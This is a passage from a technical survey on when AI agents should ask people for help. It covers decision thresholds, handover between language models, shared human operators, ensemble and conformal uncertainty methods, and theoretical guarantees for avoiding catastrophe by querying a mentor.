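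An advantage of the researchers' choice is that nobody has to put a number on how bad a crash is. A developer who cannot give that number could instead limit missed opportunities to ask. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani and Noorani, 2026) minimises how often an agent seeks support, while capping the probability that it acts alone where support would have materially improved its output. The best policy is again a threshold, but on the value of the support rather than the probability of error. The two differ when the agent is likely to be wrong and the person has nothing better to offer.

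### Deciding while the work is under way

When an agent takes many actions in a row, $L$ has to include the losses that an action leads to later as well as the immediate damage. In Flappy Bird, for example, climbing towards a copper pipe does no harm until the bird arrives there too high. Besides acting alone or asking now, the agent can also continue for a moment, gather evidence and then decide.

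Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a small language model should pass a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. The calculation has the same form when the helper is a person. The small model answers in steps, and each step yields a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Labelled examples of past answers show how often each signal occurs in right answers and in wrong ones.

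From these signals the agent keeps a running belief $b$, the probability that its finished answer will be correct. Each signal changes the log-odds of this belief by a fixed amount:

$$\log\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, assuming the signals are independent given whether the answer is right. Shaikh acknowledges that real signals don't meet this assumption.

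Let $c$ now be the cost of handing the task over, $h$ the probability that the stronger model gets it right, $\kappa$ the cost of one more step and $m$ the number of steps left. Handing over now costs $c + (1-h)L$ on average. Finishing alone costs $m\kappa + (1-b)L$. The agent should prefer to hand over if

$$b < h - \frac{c}{L} + \frac{m\kappa}{L}.$$

If the helper is always right ($h = 1$) and no steps remain ($m = 0$), this becomes the break-even rule, $b < 1 - c/L$.

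The formula compares only two options, so it ignores the possibility of waiting for one more signal. Waiting doesn't change the belief on average, but it can improve the decision. If a belief of 50% is equally likely to move to 80% or 20%, its average stays at 50%, yet the agent can then finish the first kind of task and hand over the second. The best policy takes this into account through *optimal stopping*, which works backwards from the last step. Write $V_t(b)$ for the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. Before the last step,

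$$V_t(b) = \min\big\{\,c + (1-h)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{\text{new}})]\,\big\}.$$

The agent can either hand over now or incur a penalty for taking one more step and then choose again. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold on $b$, though the threshold can differ from step to step.

In a simulation with 40 steps, the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for a step. Under the two-option formula, the threshold started at 0.828, so the agent handed over 62% of tasks after a single signal and 68% in all, reaching 93.4% accuracy. With optimal stopping, the threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. The agent then handed over 40% of tasks, reached 96.0% accuracy and used less computation.

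A single well-chosen threshold did almost as well, with 95.8% accuracy with the same amount of computing, so most of the gain came from avoiding hasty handovers. The result also exceeds the stronger model's own 90%, but this is an artifact of the simulation, which, as Shaikh points out, made the stronger model equally reliable on easy and hard tasks.

Accurate beliefs matter more than the choice of threshold. Shaikh proves that an agent using the two-option formula with inaccurate beliefs loses at most $L$ times the average gap between its beliefs and the correct ones. In the simulation, Shaikh then gave some wrong answers the same signals as right ones. When 30% of the wrong answers were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, because the disguised errors looked like successes. Similarly, a car that mistakes an ambulance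 for a large white car has no signal that it should ask for help.

Shaikh also tested the approach on 257 short programming tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that could hand over to one of 7 billion. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the large model alone solved 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Handing over a random 37% would have solved about 69%, so the belief helped to choose which tasks to hand over. A method that let the small model finish its answer before deciding whether to hand over generated about 40% more text to reach the same accuracy.

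The pair produced slightly fewer words in total than the small model working alone, but the larger model's words are more expensive, so the real cost was higher. Shaikh tested only a fixed threshold, with one pair of models on one set of tasks. We don't yet know whether optimal stopping would work better with real models.

### When many agents need the same person

The break-even rule treats $c$ as fixed, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list this among the limits of their model. If one person supervises a whole fleet of cars, every question also delays the questions behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add this delay to the price. If a new question costs the rest of the queue $d$, an agent should ask when

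$$e > \frac{c + d}{L}.$$

The harm from delay, $d$, grows with the length of the queue, so the threshold rises as the queue fills. For example, the agent from before has a 0.8% chance of error, and an error is as bad as 1,000 questions. If nobody is waiting, the threshold is 0.1%, so the agent asks. If its question would cause delays as bad as nine more questions, the threshold is 1%, so the agent acts without asking, even though the road is the same.

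An agent's threshold for asking can rise only so far if some risks are too high for it to take alone. Suppose those risks lead to 600 questions an hour and the operators can answer 500. Wang and Rachev prove that no policy can then keep the system safe and also stop the queue from growing forever. Whoever runs the fleet has to hire more operators or send out fewer cars.

People who review AI output face a similar trade-off. In a model from *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), reviewers under pressure rationally let more drafts through unchecked, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases pile up, and finds that beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more cases makes the system less safe. Because this result comes only from a model, Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers.

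An agent that lacks information can sometimes find it without asking the person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person, each with a task that needs one missing piece of information. For example, an agent buying parts may not know the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question at any point. The person is available in each period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question at a time. Each unfinished task adds a penalty that grows with its urgency, and searches, notifications and answers add penalties too.

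The main negative result is that no task-by-task ranking of questions can always be right. Suppose each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of succeeding for A, 10% for B and 0% for C. The table gives the lowest expected total penalty for each choice of whom the person answers first, assuming the person is always available.

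| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Adding a third task, C, puts B ahead of A, although neither has changed. A will probably be resolved without the person's help, so they can deal with B in the meantime and then be free for C.

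An exact solution soon becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with pairs. They calculate the cost of each task as if it had its own person, then add a price for every pair that has to share one. If neither task has any other work or a useful search left, the less urgent of the two waits an extra $1/a$ periods on average. The price is therefore

$$\frac{\min(w_1, w_2)}{a},$$

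where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the costs of delaying each task by one period. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, it comes to 2. The resulting policy is exactly optimal for up to two unresolved tasks, and costs at most twice the optimum when only the person can supply the missing information.

Over 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy did 0.07% worse than the optimum on average and 1.87% worse at most. Without the pair prices, it did 1.24% worse on average and 21% worse at most. That version asked too much and searched too little because it didn't account for how a successful search also frees the person for others. The advantage of including the prices grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

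A policy that asks few questions is not necessarily a good one. An agent with other work to do can ask early and do that work until the answer arrives, whereas an agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one example, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent was given a single unit of other work, under the best policy in each case.

The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a scripted program in place of the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pair prices cut costs by 11.2% on average. The saving varied widely across the ten groups of tasks (standard deviation 27.2%), but their model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the prices made no difference.

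All these agents identified the information they lacked and never acted on a guess. An agent in a blind spot doesn't detect that anything is missing, so it must estimate its probability of error before it can queue for help.

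## Can an agent use its own uncertainty to choose its questions?

An agent can also estimate its errors without people's labels, by asking for help whenever its own model is unsure what to do. This requires no record of past mistakes, and the agent can ask in situations where nobody has given feedback. But it won't ask when it is confident in a wrong action, as a self-driving car can be when it mistakes an ambulance for a large white car.

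### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A self-driving car that has driven only on dry roads is unsure how to brake on snow, and practice on snow would fix that. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind the agent collects, because the data lack the information needed to resolve it. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, more instructions like that one would not reveal which bowl this person means.

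A person can help with both, by showing the car how to brake or telling the robot which bowl to take. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that the best question is the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty that matters for the decision. The thing the agent is least sure of isn't always worth asking about. If the two bowls are identical, the robot can pick either without asking.

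### Disagreement among several policies

A common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same task and see how much they disagree. Their outputs are similar where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. Suppose five networks propose steering angles for a car of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. The variance is 0.4, so the car can steer by the average. If they propose −20, −5, 0, 10 and 15 degrees, the variance is 150, and the car should ask for help.

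Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used this measure to decide when a learner could take over from an expert during training. The learner acts only if

$$\sigma^2 \le \chi \quad \text{and} \quad \|\bar a - a_{\text{expert}}\|^2 \le \tau,$$

where $\bar a$ is the networks' average action, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\chi$ and $\tau$ are thresholds that the developer chooses. The researchers call the first condition the doubt rule and the second the discrepancy rule. The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action, so only the doubt rule can tell an agent to call someone who isn't already involved.

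On a simulated pendulum, the doubt rule let the learner act in situations close to those in its training data. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous situations where it agreed with the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss in the joint performance of learner and expert.

The doubt rule treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous, which makes sense if the expert keeps well away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity. A robot that feeds people has to bring a spoon close to someone's mouth at every meal, so the most delicate moment is also very familiar.

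*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a second reason to ask. The robot calls a person if its networks disagree, or if a separate network predicts that it is unlikely to complete the task from where it is. The developer sets a budget, such as asking in 1% of time steps, and the method sets the thresholds for disagreement and predicted success to match. In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder.

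| When the robot gets help | Successes alone, after training | Successes with help available |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement or predicted failure | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagreement only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Predicted failure only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| A person watches and decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Ten people then each supervised three such robots at once while playing a memory game between requests. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods. Part of this success has little to do with the agent's uncertainty, because the network that predicts failure is trained on records of which attempts reached the goal.

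Researchers still use EnsembleDAgger as a baseline, for example in *CubeDAgger* (2025). *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists newer signals from *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. One signal comes from the error measure used in training, and another from the noise removal.

### Asking when more than one action remains

Disagreement has no natural threshold, because a variance of 0.4 does not translate into an error rate. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, solves this problem by turning a model's confidence scores, however unreliable, into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

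Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration then takes four steps:

1. Collect $N$ scenarios typical of the robot's work and have a person mark the right option in each.
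2. Give each scenario a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate the user will accept. Call it $\hat q$.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$.

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

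Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The threshold is the score at position $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal bowl, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If the confidence is 0.80 for the plastic bowl and 0.15 for the metal bowl, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

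The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so there is an 80% chance that it is among the lowest eight and the right option stays in the set. The model's confidences don't have to be accurate for this to hold, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks more often.

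Ren and colleagues calibrated their method with 400 scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that its instructions only partly revealed. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen test, an older language model, GPT-3.5, still met the target of 85%, but needed help 86% of the time, compared with the newer model's 67%.

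### Telling an unclear request from a missing skill

A robot can know exactly what a person wants and still be unable to do it. Ren and colleagues assumed that the robot could carry out any step it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot draws ten possible movements from its policy, and a learned model of the world predicts where each would lead. A model that handles both images and text describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above".

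The robot then chooses between three responses based on the set of options that conformal prediction produces. If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take the controls and later learns from the correction.

The model's raw confidences were too high to be useful. For example, when a user told it to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", it favoured the right-hand hole and ignored the possibility that the user was left-handed. The researchers had the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it rated the movements, which kept the calibrated sets small. When the model instead reasoned step by step before giving its confidence, the robot asked for clarification in nearly every case.

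Yuan and colleagues compared the share of time steps that required a person under their method and two alternatives.

| Task | Calibrated set | A person watches and decides | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement between networks causes needless questions because there are many good ways to grasp a cup, so the networks can differ even when each is right. Action mismatch noise causes false alarms for the same reason. The comparison somewhat favours the calibrated set because the researchers counted a spoken clarification as a single time step.

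Other recent work adapts the guarantee to moving robots. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people change course in response to a robot, so a new plan makes the calibration data outdated. Its robot recalculates the sets for each plan using simulated pedestrians. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) warns that treating all cases as equally uncertain can leave safety-critical ones with too little protection. Its method learns a score that varies with features of the scene.

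### Asking about behaviour that never happened

All these agents wait until they are in a situation before they ask about it, which can be too late if the situation is dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that asks about imagined situations instead. The agent first learns a model of the world, which predicts how episodes begin and what follows from each action. It uses this model to generate short sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of four networks learns to predict these labels, and the agent later plans its actions to earn the rewards the networks predict.

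ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence:

- sequences on which the four networks disagree most;
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, to reveal bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good;
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger that would otherwise be rare;
- sequences that differ most from those already labelled.

For each kind, the method searches for the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

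$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ measures how well the sequence serves its purpose, such as causing disagreement, and $p$ is the sequence's probability under the model of the world. A large $\lambda$ keeps the sequences realistic, and lowering it allows stranger, more informative sequences.

In the safety test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner near the trap during the test. Two comparison methods asked only about places the agent visited in training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. ReQueST asked about imagined positions inside the trap, learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and produced an agent that never entered it.

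The result shows that the idea can work, but the conditions were very favourable. A program simulated the user, and the researchers wrote the model of the world by hand for this task. They also set $\lambda$ to zero, so ReQueST could ask about any position on the map, including ones the agent could not have reached in a single step. The method should fail on this task with fully realistic sequences, as the researchers expected when they designed it. In a car-racing game with a learned model of the world, the opposite setting worked best because unrealistic images were hard to interpret.

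Learning the model can itself be dangerous. In the racing game, for example, the agent learned it by driving at random. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing one model for many tasks, or learning it from safe demonstrations. The label spreading described earlier also uses a model of the world to cover places the agent has not visited, but it assumes the labels for those places, while ReQueST gets them from a person.

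### Confident and wrong

Ramakrishnan and colleagues raised the central objection to all of these methods in 2020. An agent that lacks a relevant feature has misleading uncertainty estimates, so it makes mistakes where its confidence is high. The severity of this problem depends on the data the agent has learned from.

If the simulator had no ambulances, driving on was right for every large white vehicle in the training data. Five networks trained on these data would all propose driving on. The variance of their proposals would be close to zero for both a family car and an ambulance, because both produce the same input, and adding more networks would not change this.

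Now suppose the car learns from real drives in which one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance. A good driver continues at 50 km/h for the family cars and stops for the ambulance. A network that minimises squared error learns the average, which is 45 km/h. With enough data all five networks learn the same average, so they agree on a speed that is wrong for both vehicles. Training each network to also predict the standard deviation of the right speeds, which is 15 km/h here, would reveal the problem. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, which the networks in EnsembleDAgger did not measure. But if only one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 km/h, which looks like ordinary variation in speed.

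Conformal prediction has a similar weakness because its guarantee is an average over scenarios, so all the permitted errors can fall on the same rare danger. Suppose a car calibrates on large white vehicles for which people have marked the right action, and one in 1,000 is an ambulance. If the car's prediction set always contains only "drive on", it includes the right action 99.9% of the time. That meets a target of 85%, or even 99%, but the car never stops for an ambulance.

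A stricter target changes this, but it requires more labelled encounters and can make the car ask more questions. With a target of 99.95%, step 3 of the calibration needs at least 1,999 labelled encounters, because with fewer, the position is past the end of the list. If those encounters include an ambulance, "pull over" enters the set for every large white vehicle, and the car asks about all of them. A score that adapts to the scene cannot do better, because no feature of the scene distinguishes the two vehicles.

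The average holds even for an agent with missing features, as long as the calibration scenarios resemble the real ones and the labels come from people who saw what the vehicle was. Calibration in a simulator without ambulances would give no guarantee for roads that have them. Ren and colleagues name a related problem as their main limitation. Their guarantee of completed tasks assumes that the text given to the language model fully describes the objects in the scene.

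Showing the user imagined behaviour does not solve the problem either, because a world model trained without ambulances cannot generate one. If it generates a large white vehicle, the user sees a large white car and correctly labels driving past it as acceptable.

Human labels give the agent information it lacks, because the person reacts to what the vehicle really is. Conformal prediction also uses such labels, but only to set one threshold for all situations. Blind-spot detection links each label to the situation in which a person gave it, so a single justified objection can permanently mark "large white vehicle close by" as a blind spot.

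### Do experiments favour labels or doubt?

The most direct comparison involves the driving method of Cai and colleagues described earlier, which uses action mismatches to predict when an expert would step in. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement for each method, its policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger's and 58% for ThriftyDAgger's.

Two recorded drives show why disagreement did worse. In one, a car in front of a novice agent suddenly turned and the expert judged that the agent needed help, but the networks' variance stayed below the threshold. In the other, a more proficient agent came to a curve it could handle, but the variance exceeded the threshold.

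Part of the advantage came from asking early. The method passes each warning back to the moments that led up to it, and without this step success fell to 57%, about the same as for the methods based on doubt. The expert was a program rather than a person, and it completed only 84% of test drives itself. The agent could perceive the turning car, so the test did not cover dangers that the agent cannot detect.

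Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a broader test of 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. An agent that had mastered one set of tasks was given harder or different ones, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours. At each step it could act alone or take a penalty and give control to an expert program it had never worked with before.

No method performed best in more than three of the environments. Asking for help at random moments, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of confidence in the next action did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten environments. The agents' uncertainty was therefore a weak guide to when they needed help, even though these tasks were not designed to hide a feature from them.

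The researchers also trained policies for asking in the test environments, with the expert present and rewards for good results, an advantage a real agent would not have beforehand. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when their input included what the agent perceived than when it was only the agent's internal signals. This supports the design of the blind-spot classifier, which also predicts errors from what the agent perceives. No people took part, so the result does not show that people's labels would work as well as those rewards.

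None of these experiments compares a blind-spot model with the agent's own uncertainty when a feature is missing, but the two miss different errors, so an agent could use both. Labels reveal dangers that the agent can't perceive, but only in or near the situations where people gave them. In the Flappy Bird experiment described earlier, the agent did badly after it climbed to heights that no demonstration had covered. It had often flown that high in training, so disagreement among copies of its *policy* would probably not have stopped it. But several *blind-spot models* might have disagreed enough to stop it, because none had labels for those heights.

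## Can asking for help guarantee safety?

Conformal prediction can limit how often a robot fails, but even a 1% failure rate is too high if a single failure does permanent harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can bring its *total* risk of catastrophe close to zero while asking for help less and less often. The paper proves that this is impossible in general, but possible if the person who answers follows a policy simple enough to learn. The agent must also perceive everything that policy depends on, which it does not do in a blind spot.

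### Errors that cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms try every action and keep the ones that work, which is reasonable only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it can never undo that choice, so it needs someone to tell it beforehand.

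In the 2024 model, an agent works for $T$ steps. At each step $t$, it perceives a situation $o_t$ and either takes an action $a_t$ or asks a *mentor*, an oracle that answers with the action it would take itself. The payoff $\mu_t(o_t,a_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product

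$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(o_t,a_t).$$

Small risks accumulate quickly because the probabilities of staying safe at each step multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely does not learn how likely a crash was.

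Standard learning theory requires only that the *average* regret per step approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has a mistake rate of 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

### Why a few questions are not enough

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: an action that the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Formally, if $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, there is a constant $G$ such that for any two situations $o$ and $o'$,

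$$|\mu_t(o,\pi^m(o)) - \mu_t(o,\pi^m(o'))| \le G\,\|o-o'\|.$$

The left side is the change in safety from using the mentor's answer for $o'$ in situation $o$, and $\|o-o'\|$ is the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks for help at a rate approaching zero. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

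The proof constructs a world in which answers apply to other situations as little as the assumption allows. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky, especially near the middle of the section. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one, so it has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

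Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, with $G = 1$. A wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The agent can ask in at most 1% of the sections, so it guesses wrong in about 495,000 steps. Its chance of getting through safely is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the agent would get through about 78% of the time even if it guessed wrong at every step.

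### A guarantee for learnable policies

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern that the agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's policy instead belongs to a known, learnable class, an agent can reduce both its regret and the rate at which it asks for help towards zero.

They use two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of policies that brake whenever the gap to the car ahead is below some fixed distance has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for the larger of two gaps but not the smaller. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations. The braking policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension,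 because the adversary can keep choosing gaps close to the unknown distance.

The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and enough randomness in the situations to stop an adversary from choosing them exactly. For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
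2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Pick a policy, favouring those with high weights, and look up its action.
4. Among the stored answers, find the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
5. If that situation is further away than a threshold $\delta$, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it. Otherwise, take the chosen policy's action.

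For example, if the chosen policy would make the car drive past a parked lorry, the car checks whether the mentor has driven past something in a similar situation.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, meaning steps where the chosen policy differs from the mentor. The similarity check limits the harm from each one to $G\delta$, because the mentor took the same action in a situation no more than $\delta$ away. The regret is therefore at most

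$$\text{number of mistakes} \times G\delta.$$

With 50 mistakes and $G\delta = 0.0001$, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most half a percentage point below the mentor's. A smaller $\delta$ makes each mistake less harmful but leads to more questions. The algorithm chooses $\delta$ based on the planned number of steps, so a longer run has a tighter limit on total regret, even though the agent has more chances to fail.

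The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy. It need not be the best policy, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor.
- The mentor answers every question before the agent has to act.
- The agent knows a learnable class that contains the mentor's policy.
- Local generalisation holds.
- The agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones.
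- The agent perceives everything that the mentor's action and the payoffs depend on.

Some assumption like local generalisation is necessary. Suppose the mentor acts differently only in one small interval of situations, and a single mistake is fatal. The class of such policies has a finite VC dimension, but an agent that asks few questions will probably not find the interval before it makes a mistake there.

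### When actions change what happens next

The 2024 model counts only catastrophes, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. In the 2025 model, the agent also has to earn rewards, its actions affect which situations come next, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Its regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the agent ends up in "Hell", its regret therefore includes the reward it misses by being there, even if it acts as well as possible from then on.

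Plaut and colleagues proved that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help can still approach zero with infinitely many possible situations. They used three *reductions*, each of which solves a harder problem with an algorithm for an easier one.

The first reduction converts an algorithm that sees the right action at every step into an *active learner*, which sees the right action only when it asks. The active learner asks at random steps and learns only from those. If the original algorithm makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the active learner makes at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ mistakes in $T$ steps with about $k$ questions. For example, if the active learner asks in a tenth of the steps, its limit on mistakes is ten times the original's limit for that number of steps.

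The second reduction adds the similarity check from the 2024 algorithm to an active learner, making it an agent that avoids catastrophe. The proof applies to any active learner that makes few enough mistakes, whereas the 2024 proof covered only one algorithm.

The third reduction requires no change to the algorithm. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these functions measure the chance of ending up in a particular set of situations. The agent is therefore likely to reach similar situations to the mentor, act similarly in them, and earn a similar reward.

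The number of questions is a serious practical obstacle. If $D$ numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2D+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Halving that limit takes $2^{2D+2}$ times as many steps, which is 256 times as many for Catcher ($D=3$), 4,096 times for Flappy Bird ($D=5$), and about four million times when $D=10$. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it doesn't have to explore every region by asking.

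### Two underlying states, one situation

The safety guarantee fails when noise in the state representation makes different situations look the same to the agent. Suppose the mentor has told a car to drive on past a large white vehicle. The next large white vehicle is an ambulance, but the car can't distinguish it from the first. The distance between the two situations is therefore zero, so the car treats the second as familiar and drives on without asking. Local generalisation would require driving on to be exactly as safe as pulling over, which is what the mentor would choose. No value of $G$ can make this true, because $G$ is multiplied by a distance of zero.

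The random questions in step 2 do not fix this. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a policy that drives on disagrees with the mentor once in 1,000 answers, while one that pulls over disagrees 999 times. The weights therefore favour driving on, as a majority vote would. The algorithm also stores only the answers from step 5, so the conflicting answer about the ambulance never affects the similarity check.

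Suppose that driving on has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when the vehicle is an ambulance. Driving on at each encounter with a large white vehicle carries an average risk of one in 10,000, so the car has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without a catastrophe and a 0.005% chance of getting through 100,000. The mentor would get through all of them. The car can match the mentor only by asking at every encounter, so how often it asks cannot fall toward zero as long as large white vehicles keep appearing at the same rate.

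The theorem would still apply if the mentor saw no more than the car does, but that mentor would drive past ambulances too.

A developer could change the algorithm to store every answer and ask for help whenever the answers for similar situations conflict. This would use the same evidence as a blind-spot model. Once the mentor had answered a question about an ambulance, the car would be safer around white vehicles, but it would have to keep asking about them indefinitely.

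The agent may also be able to recover the missing information from earlier steps. The Waymo car that hit cross-traffic had seen the police officer a moment before, so including the last few seconds in the situation would have distinguished the two states. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates information that only the expert can see from noise that neither the expert nor the agent can see. A related method in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses earlier steps to prevent this noise from distorting what the agent learns. But earlier steps cannot help if an ambulance has looked like an ordinary white car from the start.

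### When two mentors differ

Suppose two mentors take turns answering the agent's questions, and one overtakes cyclists where the other waits behind them. If the agent doesn't know who is answering, no single policy fits all the answers, so the limit on the number of mistakes no longer applies.

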